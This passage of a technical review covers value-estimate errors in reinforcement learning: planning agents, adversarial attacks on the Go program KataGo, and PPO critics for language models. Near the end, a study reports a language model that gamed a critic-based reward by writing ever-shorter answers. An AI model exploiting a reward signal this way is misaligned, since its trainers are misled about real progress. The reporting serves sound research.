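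The gain came from acting in the old states, not just from storing them. When Lan and colleagues kept all of SAC's past experience instead of only the latest million steps, its failure rate fell by just a few points on the humanoid and rose on Walker2d. Starting from other agents' states also worked, but only with many agents. With 16, the humanoid's failure rate was 13.2%, but this took about 16 times as much training as self-trajectory augmentation. With one, the failure rate was 55.7%, perhaps because the new agent became too specialised in the other agent's runs.

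### Newer agents and easier games

Later tests found the same weakness in tasks that had become easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) changed Atari games by editing the game's memory while it ran. In one version of the road-crossing game Freeway, all the cars stand still. In a version of Pong, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. Earlier work had shown that Pong agents use the opponent's position to judge where the ball is, which works only while the opponent follows the ball.

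More than 120 people practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original and a changed version. Their scores rose in 13 of the games. The best of the standard agents, IMPALA, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15, and the others lost more. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they could keep learning while they played the changed version and the agents could not. IMPALA also started from a very high level, and it still scored above human experts on average across a larger set of changed games. The study tested changed games rather than unusual states of the original ones, and it didn't measure value estimates, so it adds evidence of fragile behaviour without showing whether that behaviour is linked to value error.

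Agents trained by reinforcement learning tend to recover better than agents trained only to imitate. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared the two methods on a model that controls a robot arm from images and instructions. In the runs it describes, the model trained by reinforcement learning recovered after a failed grasp or after an object moved partway through the task. The imitation-trained model continued without adjusting, probably because its training recordings contained no such events. During training, the reinforcement learner had also moved the arm through a wider range of positions and angles, much as DAgger exposes an imitator to states that the expert never enters.

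But reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that variety. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), a study of drone racing, found that policies trained on a single track had in effect memorised one flight path. Adding a gate along that path made the drone crash, even though staying on the path would still have taken it through every gate. Training on many tracks produced a policy that flew 14.5% slower than the single-track policies but could fly unfamiliar tracks, and its value estimates were high over a broader range of states.

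## Do planning agents need accurate values off their usual path?

A planning agent simulates possible moves before it makes one. It needs a model that predicts the next state and reward for each action. In chess or Go, the rules of the game provide this model. The agent never makes most of the moves it simulates, so wrong values in states off its usual path can affect its choice at every step. By contrast, an agent that acts greedily on a table of Q-values uses only the entries for its current state to choose an action.

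Suppose an agent in the four-state world has an exact model of where each move leads and what reward it earns, and stores one value per state. The values of A, B and C are correct, at 7, 8 and 9, but the value of D is 12 instead of 7. In each state, the agent simulates every sequence of a fixed number of moves. For each sequence, it adds up the rewards, plus the stored value of the last state unless the episode has ended. It takes the first move of the sequence with the highest total, and breaks ties in favour of forward.

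| Moves it looks ahead | Best sequence it finds in B | What happens from A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | side (11) | it moves between D and B forever |
| 2 | forward, side (10) | it reaches the goal |
| 3 | side, return, side (9) | it moves between B and D forever |
| 4 or more | forward, forward (8) | it reaches the goal |

As the agent searches deeper, the effect of a wrong value can disappear and then return. With two moves of lookahead, any sequence that starts with side also includes a move out of D, so it ends in B or the pit and never uses D's stored value. With three, the agent can plan to go to D, back to B and to D again, which uses the inflated value. Each extra move subtracts 1 from the plan's return, so in a longer search the detour no longer looks worthwhile.

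### How the learned policy steers the search

Searching every sequence soon becomes impossible. With ten possible moves, looking six moves ahead means checking a million sequences. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, uses Monte Carlo tree search to examine only some of them. A policy network gives each move a probability, and a value network estimates how good a position is. Each simulation works like this:

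1. Start from the current position and follow the moves with the highest scores until reaching a new position.
2. Estimate the value of that position with the value network.
3. Add the estimate to the running average of every move on the way there.

After a set number of simulations, the program favours the move it has tried most often. The score of move a in position s is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

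Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is its probability under the learned policy, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N(s) is that number summed over all moves. The constant c is about 1.25 in the version below.

The second term makes the search favour familiar moves. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and the search has tried move A in 99 simulations and move B in one. If the policy gives A a probability of 99% and B 1%, the term adds 0.12 to A's score and 0.06 to B's, so the search returns to B only if B's average value is at least 0.06 higher than A's. If the policy gives both moves 50%, the term adds 0.06 to A's score and 3.1 to B's, and the search tries B next whatever its value.

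*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes how search can overturn the network's initial assessment, for example by finding a strong reply to a move that had looked promising. Training then moves the policy towards the moves searched most, and the value network towards the result of the game. But if the policy gives a good move almost no probability, a short search may never try it.

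### MuZero's predictions for unlikely moves

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, also has to learn its model of the environment. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023, revised 2024), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how far that model can be trusted. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, all in environments without randomness. Planning improved the agents' scores throughout training.

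The researchers took states from each agent's usual path and compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions earned. For the agent's own behaviour, the predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead, but the error grew steadily over longer horizons. The longest horizons tested were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout.

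They then checked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error tended to be. Models from early in training also gave inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agents learned later, with large errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits planning, because searching longer in a model that undervalues a good policy won't reveal that the policy is good.

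To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran tree search both with the learned policy and with equal prior probabilities for every move. With equal priors, search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with a perfect model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned policy, planning in the model did somewhat better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but no better in Breakout.

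In Cart Pole, the researchers confirmed that the learned policy kept the search on sequences where the model's predictions were more accurate. The policy therefore protects the planner from errors off its usual path but also makes very different behaviour harder to find.

These experiments tested the model's predicted rewards over short horizons and did not test the value network on its own. In the planning tests, random play inside the model replaced the value network. A complete MuZero agent uses both the predicted rewards and the value network, so errors in either can distort its planning.

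### An opponent that looks for the errors

KataGo, a Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, plays far better than any human. It uses the real rules of Go, so its model of the game is perfect, but its networks still have to evaluate positions that rarely or never came up in its training games against itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to find such positions. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The opponent could run that network on any position but had no access to its parameters.

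The first successful opponent won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under computer Go rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely.

The researchers then trained a second opponent against the protected version. This opponent lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human amateurs could beat it, but it won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of games against the ordinary KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, enough for KataGo to play much better than the best humans.

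In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, so KataGo was making losing moves while its value estimates were badly wrong. This is better evidence of a link between value errors and failure than the Amidar results, because KataGo uses those estimates to choose its moves. The policy network may also have contributed by assigning too little probability to the moves that would have saved the ring.

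With more search, KataGo lost less often but still lost most games. It lost 82% of 50 games with a million simulations per move and 72% with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. A likely reason is that the positions a few moves ahead contain the same ring, so the value network's estimates for them are wrong too. Averaging many estimates doesn't remove an error they all share, so the search has to get close enough to the capture to find it.

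The weakness extended beyond one program and one sequence of moves. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people have used it against several other Go programs.

### Defences that work until the next attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against a defended version from May 2023, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

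Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and KataGo took turns to adapt to each other. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patterns, with a transformer, the type used in language models. All the attacks in this table target rings of stones:

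| Defence | Attacker's win rate (simulations per move by the defender) |
|---|---|
| None | 97% (4,096), 72% (10 million) |
| Practice positions, May 2023 | 47% (4,096), 17.5% (100,000) |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 42% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds, newly trained attacker | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
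| Transformer | 78% (65,536) |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research group FAR.AI. The rows aren't a ranking of the defences, because each attacker had a different amount of training.

Each defence worked well against the attacks the program had already faced. To human players, the new attacks differed only slightly from the old ones and were no harder to stop, but the networks didn't generalise from one to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations per move.

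The transformer had the same weakness, so KataGo's type of network can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because an agent that always plays an opponent with the same blind spots has little reason to explore them. They also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and suggest that training on enough different attacks might eventually protect a program fully.

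### When the planner gathers the training data

Planning can also leave value errors uncorrected. With two moves of lookahead, the agent described at the start of this section always reaches the goal and never visits D. If it updates only the values of states it visits, D's value stays at 12. A greedy agent would have gone to D and found the mistake.

TD-MPC2, a program that controls simulated robots, has a similar problem. At each step, its planner generates hundreds of sequences of three actions, some from a learned policy and others at random. It scores each sequence by

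r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³Q(s₃, π(s₃))

The rewards r and the final state s₃ are predictions from a learned model, and π is the learned policy. The planner refines the best action sequences, carries out one action and plans again. But training updates the Q-values towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), as if the policy would choose the next action. The planner chooses all the real actions, so if the policy selects an overrated action that the planner avoids, the agent gets no experience to correct the estimate.

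In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates at the start of an episode with average returns from 100 runs of the learned policy. The estimates were 15% too high for a one-legged robot with four action dimensions and 231% too high for a robot dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61, they were 746% too high in one task and 2,159% too high in another.

TD-MPC2 nevertheless does well on some tasks. Lin and colleagues attribute this to planning, and prove that looking H moves ahead reduces the agent's dependence on accurate values by at least a factor of γᴴ⁻¹. With their settings, γ = 0.99 and H = 3, this factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed reduction is only 2%, though the actual benefit may be larger. An overestimate that is similar for all the sequences would also do little harm.

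The proposed remedy adds a term to the policy's training that rewards it for choosing actions like the planner's. This brought the value estimates much closer to the measured returns and more than doubled the average score on the humanoid tasks. A policy that only imitated the planner did almost as well on the two tasks where it was tested, which suggests that avoiding unfamiliar actions produced most of the gain.

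Lin and colleagues measured errors against the returns of the learned policy, but the planner is what controls the robot. *DPMPC* (2026) separates the two parts of the error:

estimate − planner's value = (estimate − policy's value) + (policy's value − planner's value)

The second part is zero if the policy and the planner behave the same way. If the planner is better than the policy, this part is negative and makes the estimates too low for the planner. It can then cancel some of the overestimation in the first part.

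*Dream-MPC* (2026) found underestimation when it used TD-MPC2's Q-values to evaluate a much stronger policy for a running robot dog. If TD-MPC2 had trained without its planner, the estimates were far too low and almost the same for every episode. Training with the planner made the errors much smaller, though the estimates were still too low. The planner's random sequences had probably led the agent to good actions that its policy would have missed.

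### Adding search to an agent that works without it

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) compared value estimates with the returns the planner collected. The study added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, an agent that learns a model but normally acts without search. The two agents' models were about equally accurate, but planning improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of 17 tasks and MR.Q on only one. MR.Q's value estimates had become much too high in nearly every task, and the one task where planning helped it was the one with the least overestimation.

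Chang and colleagues then trained ten value functions instead of two and used the lowest of the ten estimates, both in training and when scoring the planner's sequences. A sequence then gets a high score only if all ten value functions rate its final state highly. Scores are averages over each set of tasks, and higher is better:

| Tasks | MR.Q, no search | MR.Q with search | Search and lowest of ten |
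|---|---|---|---|
| Gym robots | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control robots | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Humanoid with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The final version also differed in a few smaller ways, but going back to two value functions lowered its scores on all four sets, sometimes sharply. On the DeepMind Control tasks, the agent without search was still slightly better.

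The study also tested Lin and colleagues' remedy, which doubled TD-MPC2's score on the humanoid with hands from 0.22 to 0.44 and helped on the Gym robots, but slightly lowered the scores on the other two sets. Chang and colleagues suggest that imitating the planner is difficult because its choices change quickly during training.

### When more search repairs an error

Search is most likely to correct a wrong value when it can replace that value with something more reliable, such as the final result of a game. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (an older backgammon paper, posted online in 2025) describes a program that plays many simulated games to the end after each legal move. An imperfect player chooses the moves in these games, but the final score is exact. The computation grows only in proportion to the length of the game, whereas checking every sequence of moves would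 make it grow exponentially.

Looking further ahead doesn't help if the search can't find the right sequence of actions. Chang and colleagues give an example with ten actions per step, only one of which keeps a distant reward within reach. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding the right three actions, but only about a one in ten million chance of finding the right ten. The planner can fail this way even with a perfect model and perfect values, while a greedy agent using the same values would succeed.

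When search compares many options whose estimated values are partly wrong, it tends to pick options whose values are overestimated. This maximisation bias can occur even in familiar states. Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Searching Beyond the Data*, using the video game Heroes of the Storm. In the game's draft, two teams take turns choosing five characters each. They trained a network on 1.94 million recorded drafts to predict the winner, then used tree search to choose teams.

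The search did often choose teams unlike those in the training data. In 63% of its teams, some set of three characters had appeared together fewer than 25 times in that data, compared with 5% of human teams. But on 260,539 later games between people, the network's predictions were no less accurate for rare teams than for common ones. The clearest error was in the 10% of teams whose characters the network rated as working best together. These teams won about 1.4 percentage points less often than it predicted, whether they were rare or common.

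People had chosen all the teams in that test, so it can't rule out larger errors on teams the search chose. To check for such errors, Segan and colleagues built simulated versions of the game in which they knew every team's true strength. Replacing the network's estimates with the true values raised the search's win rate by 1.6 points on average. Forbidding rare combinations lowered the win rate by 2.2 to 2.7 points in most versions, because the ban also removed good teams.

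These results may depend on how far the search moved from the training data. Most of its rare teams were close to the edge of that data, and only one of 17,200 included three characters that had never appeared together in training. Its simulated opponents also chose characters much as people do, whereas KataGo's attackers had trained specifically to reach positions it misjudged.

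## Can language models improve with inaccurate value models?

A language model trained with an actor-critic method generates words using its policy, and the critic's value estimates only affect training. The model can therefore improve a great deal even when those estimates are poor.

Researchers usually train models on mathematics problems with the all-or-nothing reward described earlier, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. There is no discounting, so the true value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the current model will complete it correctly.

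### Why a wrong baseline does no harm on average

Training moves the model's parameters along the policy gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Each sampled answer gives an estimate of it:

g = Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Aₜ

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gives to token aₜ after the text sₜ, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes this token more likely. The weight Aₜ sets how far to move, and a negative weight makes the token less likely. The simplest weight is the final reward R. PPO can instead use R − V̂(sₜ), where V̂(sₜ) is the critic's estimate.

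The subtraction doesn't change the average update. Let b(s) be any amount that depends on the text so far but not on the next token. Averaged over the possible next tokens, its contribution is

Σₐ π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s) · b(s) = b(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇ log π = ∇π/π, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities always add up to 1. The derivation does not require b(s) to be close to the true value.

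Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the right answer. Then ∇ log π is 0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one:

| Baseline | Update after a right answer | Update after a wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (the true value) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |

With a baseline of 10, each update on a right answer makes that answer less likely, but the average update is still correct. The updates have higher variance, because each one differs from the average by 4.75, compared with 0.25 without a baseline. Estimating the average equally precisely therefore takes 361 times as many samples.

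This guarantee covers only averages over samples from the current model. PPO often makes several updates on one batch of answers. After the first update, those answers come from a slightly older model, so the guarantee becomes approximate.

### How bootstrapping lets errors in

PPO can also use the critic's estimates for later states. With a reward only at the end, the standard formula is

Aₜ = [V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)] + λ[V̂(sₜ₊₂) − V̂(sₜ₊₁)] + … + λⁿ[R − V̂(s_T)]

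Here s_T is the state before the last token, n is the number of tokens after the current one, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving R − V̂(sₜ), so the critic is only a baseline. At λ = 0 the weight on every token but the last is V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ). V̂(sₜ₊₁) depends on the token the model has just chosen, so its errors don't average out.

In the example above, suppose the model's choice is followed by one more token that ends the answer. The critic estimates the value as 0.3 after the right choice and 0.6 after the wrong one, but the true values are 1 and 0. At λ = 0, the average update is −0.075, so training makes the right choice less likely, and more data won't fix this. At λ = 0.95, the average is 0.234, close to the correct 0.25, because the final reward has most of the weight. The final reward has much less weight in a long answer. With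 100 tokens still to come, its weight at λ = 0.95 is only 0.6%, so almost all of the current token's credit comes from the critic.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tried values of λ from 0.95 to 1 on mathematics problems and found that 1 worked best. But when λ is 1, even a perfect critic gives no negative weight to any token in a correct answer, including the tokens of a mistake that the model later corrected. Training can then separate good steps from bad ones only by averaging over many answers.

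### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses no critic. It works as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers to the same problem.
2. Check each answer to get its reward.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Use the result as the weight for every token in that answer.

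If two of eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a right answer gets a weight of 1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that the group's average includes the answer's own reward, which biases the gradient. A similar method, RLOO, avoids this by averaging only the other answers' rewards. In a group of eight, including the answer's own reward only multiplies every weight by 7/8. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, since it gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

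GRPO's baseline is in effect an estimate of the value at the start of the problem. GRPO applies it to the whole answer, so it can't separate good steps from bad ones. A critic could in principle do so, and Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether PPO's critics can in practice.

### What the critics get wrong

To measure true values, they split answers into reasoning steps, had the model complete the answer 256 times from each step, and took the share of correct completions, which has a standard error of at most 0.03. Returning to an earlier state only requires feeding the text back into the language model.

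The critics had trained well by the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance. But when the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same state, the critic for a 7-billion-parameter model was close to chance at picking the best one for most of training. Near-ties between steps can't fully explain this, since estimates from a few fresh completions picked the best step with high accuracy. PPO training still worked, and the trained model solved 42.8% of the test problems in MATH, a set of competition questions.

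A critic can explain most of the variance and still fail to compare steps if its estimates mainly reflect how hard each problem is. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, measured this with a critic for a 4-billion-parameter model. They gave it the opening tokens of 1,024 answers and checked how often it rated answers that ended up right above answers that ended up wrong:

| Tokens shown | Ranking accuracy, all problems | Ranking accuracy, same problem | Share of variance between problems |
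|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 96% | 53% | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 97% | 60% | 98% |
| 2,048 | 97% | 65% | 96% |
| 4,096 | 98% | 84% | 91% |

Early in an answer, this critic estimated little more than the difficulty of the problem. GRPO's group average also estimates difficulty, so it isn't surprising that PPO and GRPO often get similar results.

Critics also miss the moments when an answer goes wrong. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured true values at nine points in each answer, using 128 completions per point, and checked whether the critic's estimate rose and fell with the true value between points. In one answer, a false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the critic's estimate rose by 4. The PPO critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. Even a perfect critic would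 score below 100%, because some of the measured changes are sampling noise, but an ordinary critic scored only about 51% in a separate test that kept just the clearer changes. The same model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks nevertheless rose from 23.1% to 37.5% with PPO.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's critic became less accurate as the reasoning progressed, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones vary more. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern, with a mean squared error of about 0.15 at the last position tested. Larger errors late in an answer are compatible with the improved ranking that Li and colleagues saw in longer texts. As an answer nears its end, its true value moves towards 0 or 1, which makes large errors possible but also makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

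Ranking can even improve while calibration, the match between the estimates and actual success rates, gets worse. Li and colleagues compared checkpoints of the same critic on the same sets of answers:

| | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, all problems | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| Ranking accuracy, same problem | 77.6% | 78.9% |
| Best cut-off between right and wrong answers | 0.46 | 1.08 |
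| Estimates outside the range 0 to 1 | 4% | 56% |

At step 300, more than half of the value estimates fell outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability, but they ranked answers slightly better. Such errors may not harm PPO much, because many versions subtract the batch average from the advantages before each update. When λ = 1, this cancels any error that is the same for every state.

### Three ways to get better values

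Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with value estimates from fresh completions. During training, their method, VinePPO, completes the answer nine times from each step and averages the rewards to estimate the value of that step. The advantage is the change in this average from one step to the next. The value estimates are right on average even with one completion per step, when each estimate can only be 0 or 1. In tests with one, three and nine completions, more completions gave better results, but small numbers already worked well.

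VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with two models on two sets of problems. Each training step took up to five times as long as PPO's with the smaller model and up to twice as long with the larger one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger. Kazemnejad and colleagues credit the more accurate value estimates, but the gain may not come from accuracy alone, because the two methods also used the estimates differently in the update. PPO subtracted an estimate from the final reward, while VinePPO used the difference between two estimates.

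TPPO keeps the critic but changes what it outputs. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds of success by a ratio, which is the token's likelihood in answers that go on to succeed divided by its likelihood in answers that go on to fail. If the chance of success is 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. A token that is four times as likely in successful answers as in failed ones raises the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. On a logarithmic scale, these multiplications become additions, so TPPO's critic outputs one change per token and sums them. The critic learns only from final outcomes, and each change is not guaranteed to match the true ratio.

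With a fixed policy, this raised the critic's accuracy on the direction of change only from 50.7% to 52.7%, but Wang and colleagues found differences of about 4 to 7 points during training. They also report that TPPO's advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any estimate between 0 and 1, however inaccurate, gives a right answer a positive advantage and a wrong answer a negative one. TPPO's estimates always lie in that range, while an ordinary critic's can fall outside it.

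Liang and colleagues gave the critic information that the policy doesn't have. When their critic evaluates an answer, it also receives two other answers to the same problem, each marked right or wrong. Where possible, one is right and the other is wrong. If all the other answers are wrong, the critic also receives the correct result. The baseline argument still holds because none of this information depends on the token the policy is about to choose.

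| At the last position tested | Ordinary critic | Critic with extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Successful answers rated above failed ones | 78% | 94% |
| Picking the best of several partial answers (0% is chance) | 15% | 50% |

Even for the better critic, step-by-step changes in estimated value correlated only weakly with changes in true value during the main stages of reasoning (about 0.2, compared with almost zero for the ordinary critic).

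The extra answers help because real critics are far from perfect. The model samples its answers independently, so a perfect critic could predict an answer's outcome just as well from the problem and the text so far. Liang and colleagues instead describe the extra answers as reducing uncertainty that the text alone leaves. The extra answers also reduce the need for a large critic. A 4-billion-parameter model trained using a 0.6-billion-parameter critic with the extra information averaged 47.8% on five benchmarks, compared with 43.5% for PPO with a full-sized critic.

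### When the critic supplies the reward

The baseline argument does not apply if the critic's estimate replaces the reward. Li and colleagues trained a critic on 563,200 checked answers, froze it, and trained a model using the critic's score for each answer as the only reward.

Training on the raw score failed because, among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones got lower scores. The model could therefore raise its reward by writing less, and its answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. Li and colleagues then corrected the score for length and used a cut-off to convert it to 1 or 0. After 300 steps, the model averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, close to the 41.8% that PPO achieved with a real checker. However, both runs started from 40.0%, so even the real checker produced little improvement. The cut-off also became less reliable as the model changed. At the start,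 the critic accepted 0.5 to 1 percentage point more answers than the checker did, and by step 300 the difference was about 5 points.

### How a critic that is right 57% of the time can help

A critic can also choose actions directly. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*. They used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet, that an agent carries out through text commands. They froze a language model partway through PPO training. At each step, the model proposed four actions, and the researchers tried each distinct one for a single step in a copy of the environment. The agent then took the action whose next state the critic rated highest.

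| How the agent chose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One sampled action | 54.4% |
| Most common of four actions | 56.9% |
| Most common, unless an action finished the task at once | 59.5% |
| Critic's value of the predicted next state | 66.4% |
| Critic's value of the real next state | 70.4% |

The predictions came from a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe after an action. The third row shows that most of the gain came from the critic's estimates for unfinished tasks, not from identifying actions that finished the task immediately.

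The same critic seemed poor at ranking actions. The researchers compared pairs of actions from the same state, estimated each action's chance of success from three continuations, and kept the 195 pairs whose estimates differed. The critic ordered only 57% of them correctly.

The two results are compatible because the critic was more reliable when its values were far apart. Its accuracy was 53% in the half of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 71% in the quarter with the largest. The critic correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none.

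Suppose a task involves ten choices between two actions. The first nine make almost no difference, and the tenth decides whether the agent succeeds. A critic that ranks the two actions at random in the first nine choices and correctly 11 times out of 12 in the tenth has a ranking accuracy of only 54%. An agent that follows this critic would still succeed 92% of the time, compared with 50% for one that chooses at random.

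The 57% figure also understates the critic's ability, because three continuations give only a very rough estimate of an action's success rate. If two actions succeed 60% and 50% of the time, the better one comes out ahead in only about 63% of the cases where their measured results differ, so even a perfect critic would score no higher than that on such pairs.

Gao and colleagues built this pattern into a training method, WM-PPO. It uses the world model and the critic to compare actions the agent proposed, including those it didn't take, and trains the policy towards those with higher estimated values. A comparison counts for more if earlier comparisons with a similar gap in value agreed with real outcomes. Late in training on ScienceWorld, a harder set of science tasks, the action with the higher estimated value had the better outcome in 84% of the pairs that had a large gap and different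 outcomes. When the gap was smaller, the comparisons were close to chance.

### What better critics have gained

These are the average scores on each study's main tests, in per cent:

| Study and task | Start | GRPO | PPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 14.2 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 50.3 |
| Liang and colleagues, mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 16.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 51.6 |
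| Wang and colleagues, mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.0 | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.1 | 38.5 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6 | 19.0 | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Gao and colleagues, ALFWorld | 27.0 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 87.5 |
| Gao and colleagues, ScienceWorld | 20.8 | 35.2 | 39.3 | 52.9 |

Ordinary PPO roughly doubled or tripled most of the starting scores, so poor critics did not prevent learning. In mathematics, though, GRPO, which has no critic, scored 0.4 to 2.7 points higher than PPO in all five comparisons. The new critics beat GRPO by 3 to 7 points on the Qwen models but by less than a point on Llama. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, scored 4.1 and 2.3 points below Liang and colleagues' method on the two models they tested.

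Liang and colleagues trained with λ = 1, so their critic was only a baseline and should help mainly by making updates less noisy. In that setting, the average squared weight on a token is the variance of the outcome, which is at most 0.25, plus the critic's mean squared error. Cutting that error from 0.15 to 0.05 late in an answer therefore removes a substantial share of the noise.

PPO did better than GRPO on the agent tasks, but GiGPO, which like GRPO has no critic, reached 78.1% on ALFWorld. CAPO, which changes PPO's updates without adding a world model, reached 87.2% on ALFWorld in its one run, almost the same as WM-PPO. The differences were clearer on ScienceWorld, where the best competing method reached 46.5%.

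Part of WM-PPO's gain comes from extra practice, because it replays tasks from intermediate points with different actions. PPO with this practice alone scored 78.5% on ALFWorld and 40.8% on ScienceWorld. Training the policy on the critic's comparisons raised these scores to 88.4% and 47.2%. Also using the predicted values to train the critic raised the ScienceWorld score further, to 52.9%, but made no significant difference on ALFWorld. WM-PPO needed 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours per round of training as PPO with a similar amount of real interaction.
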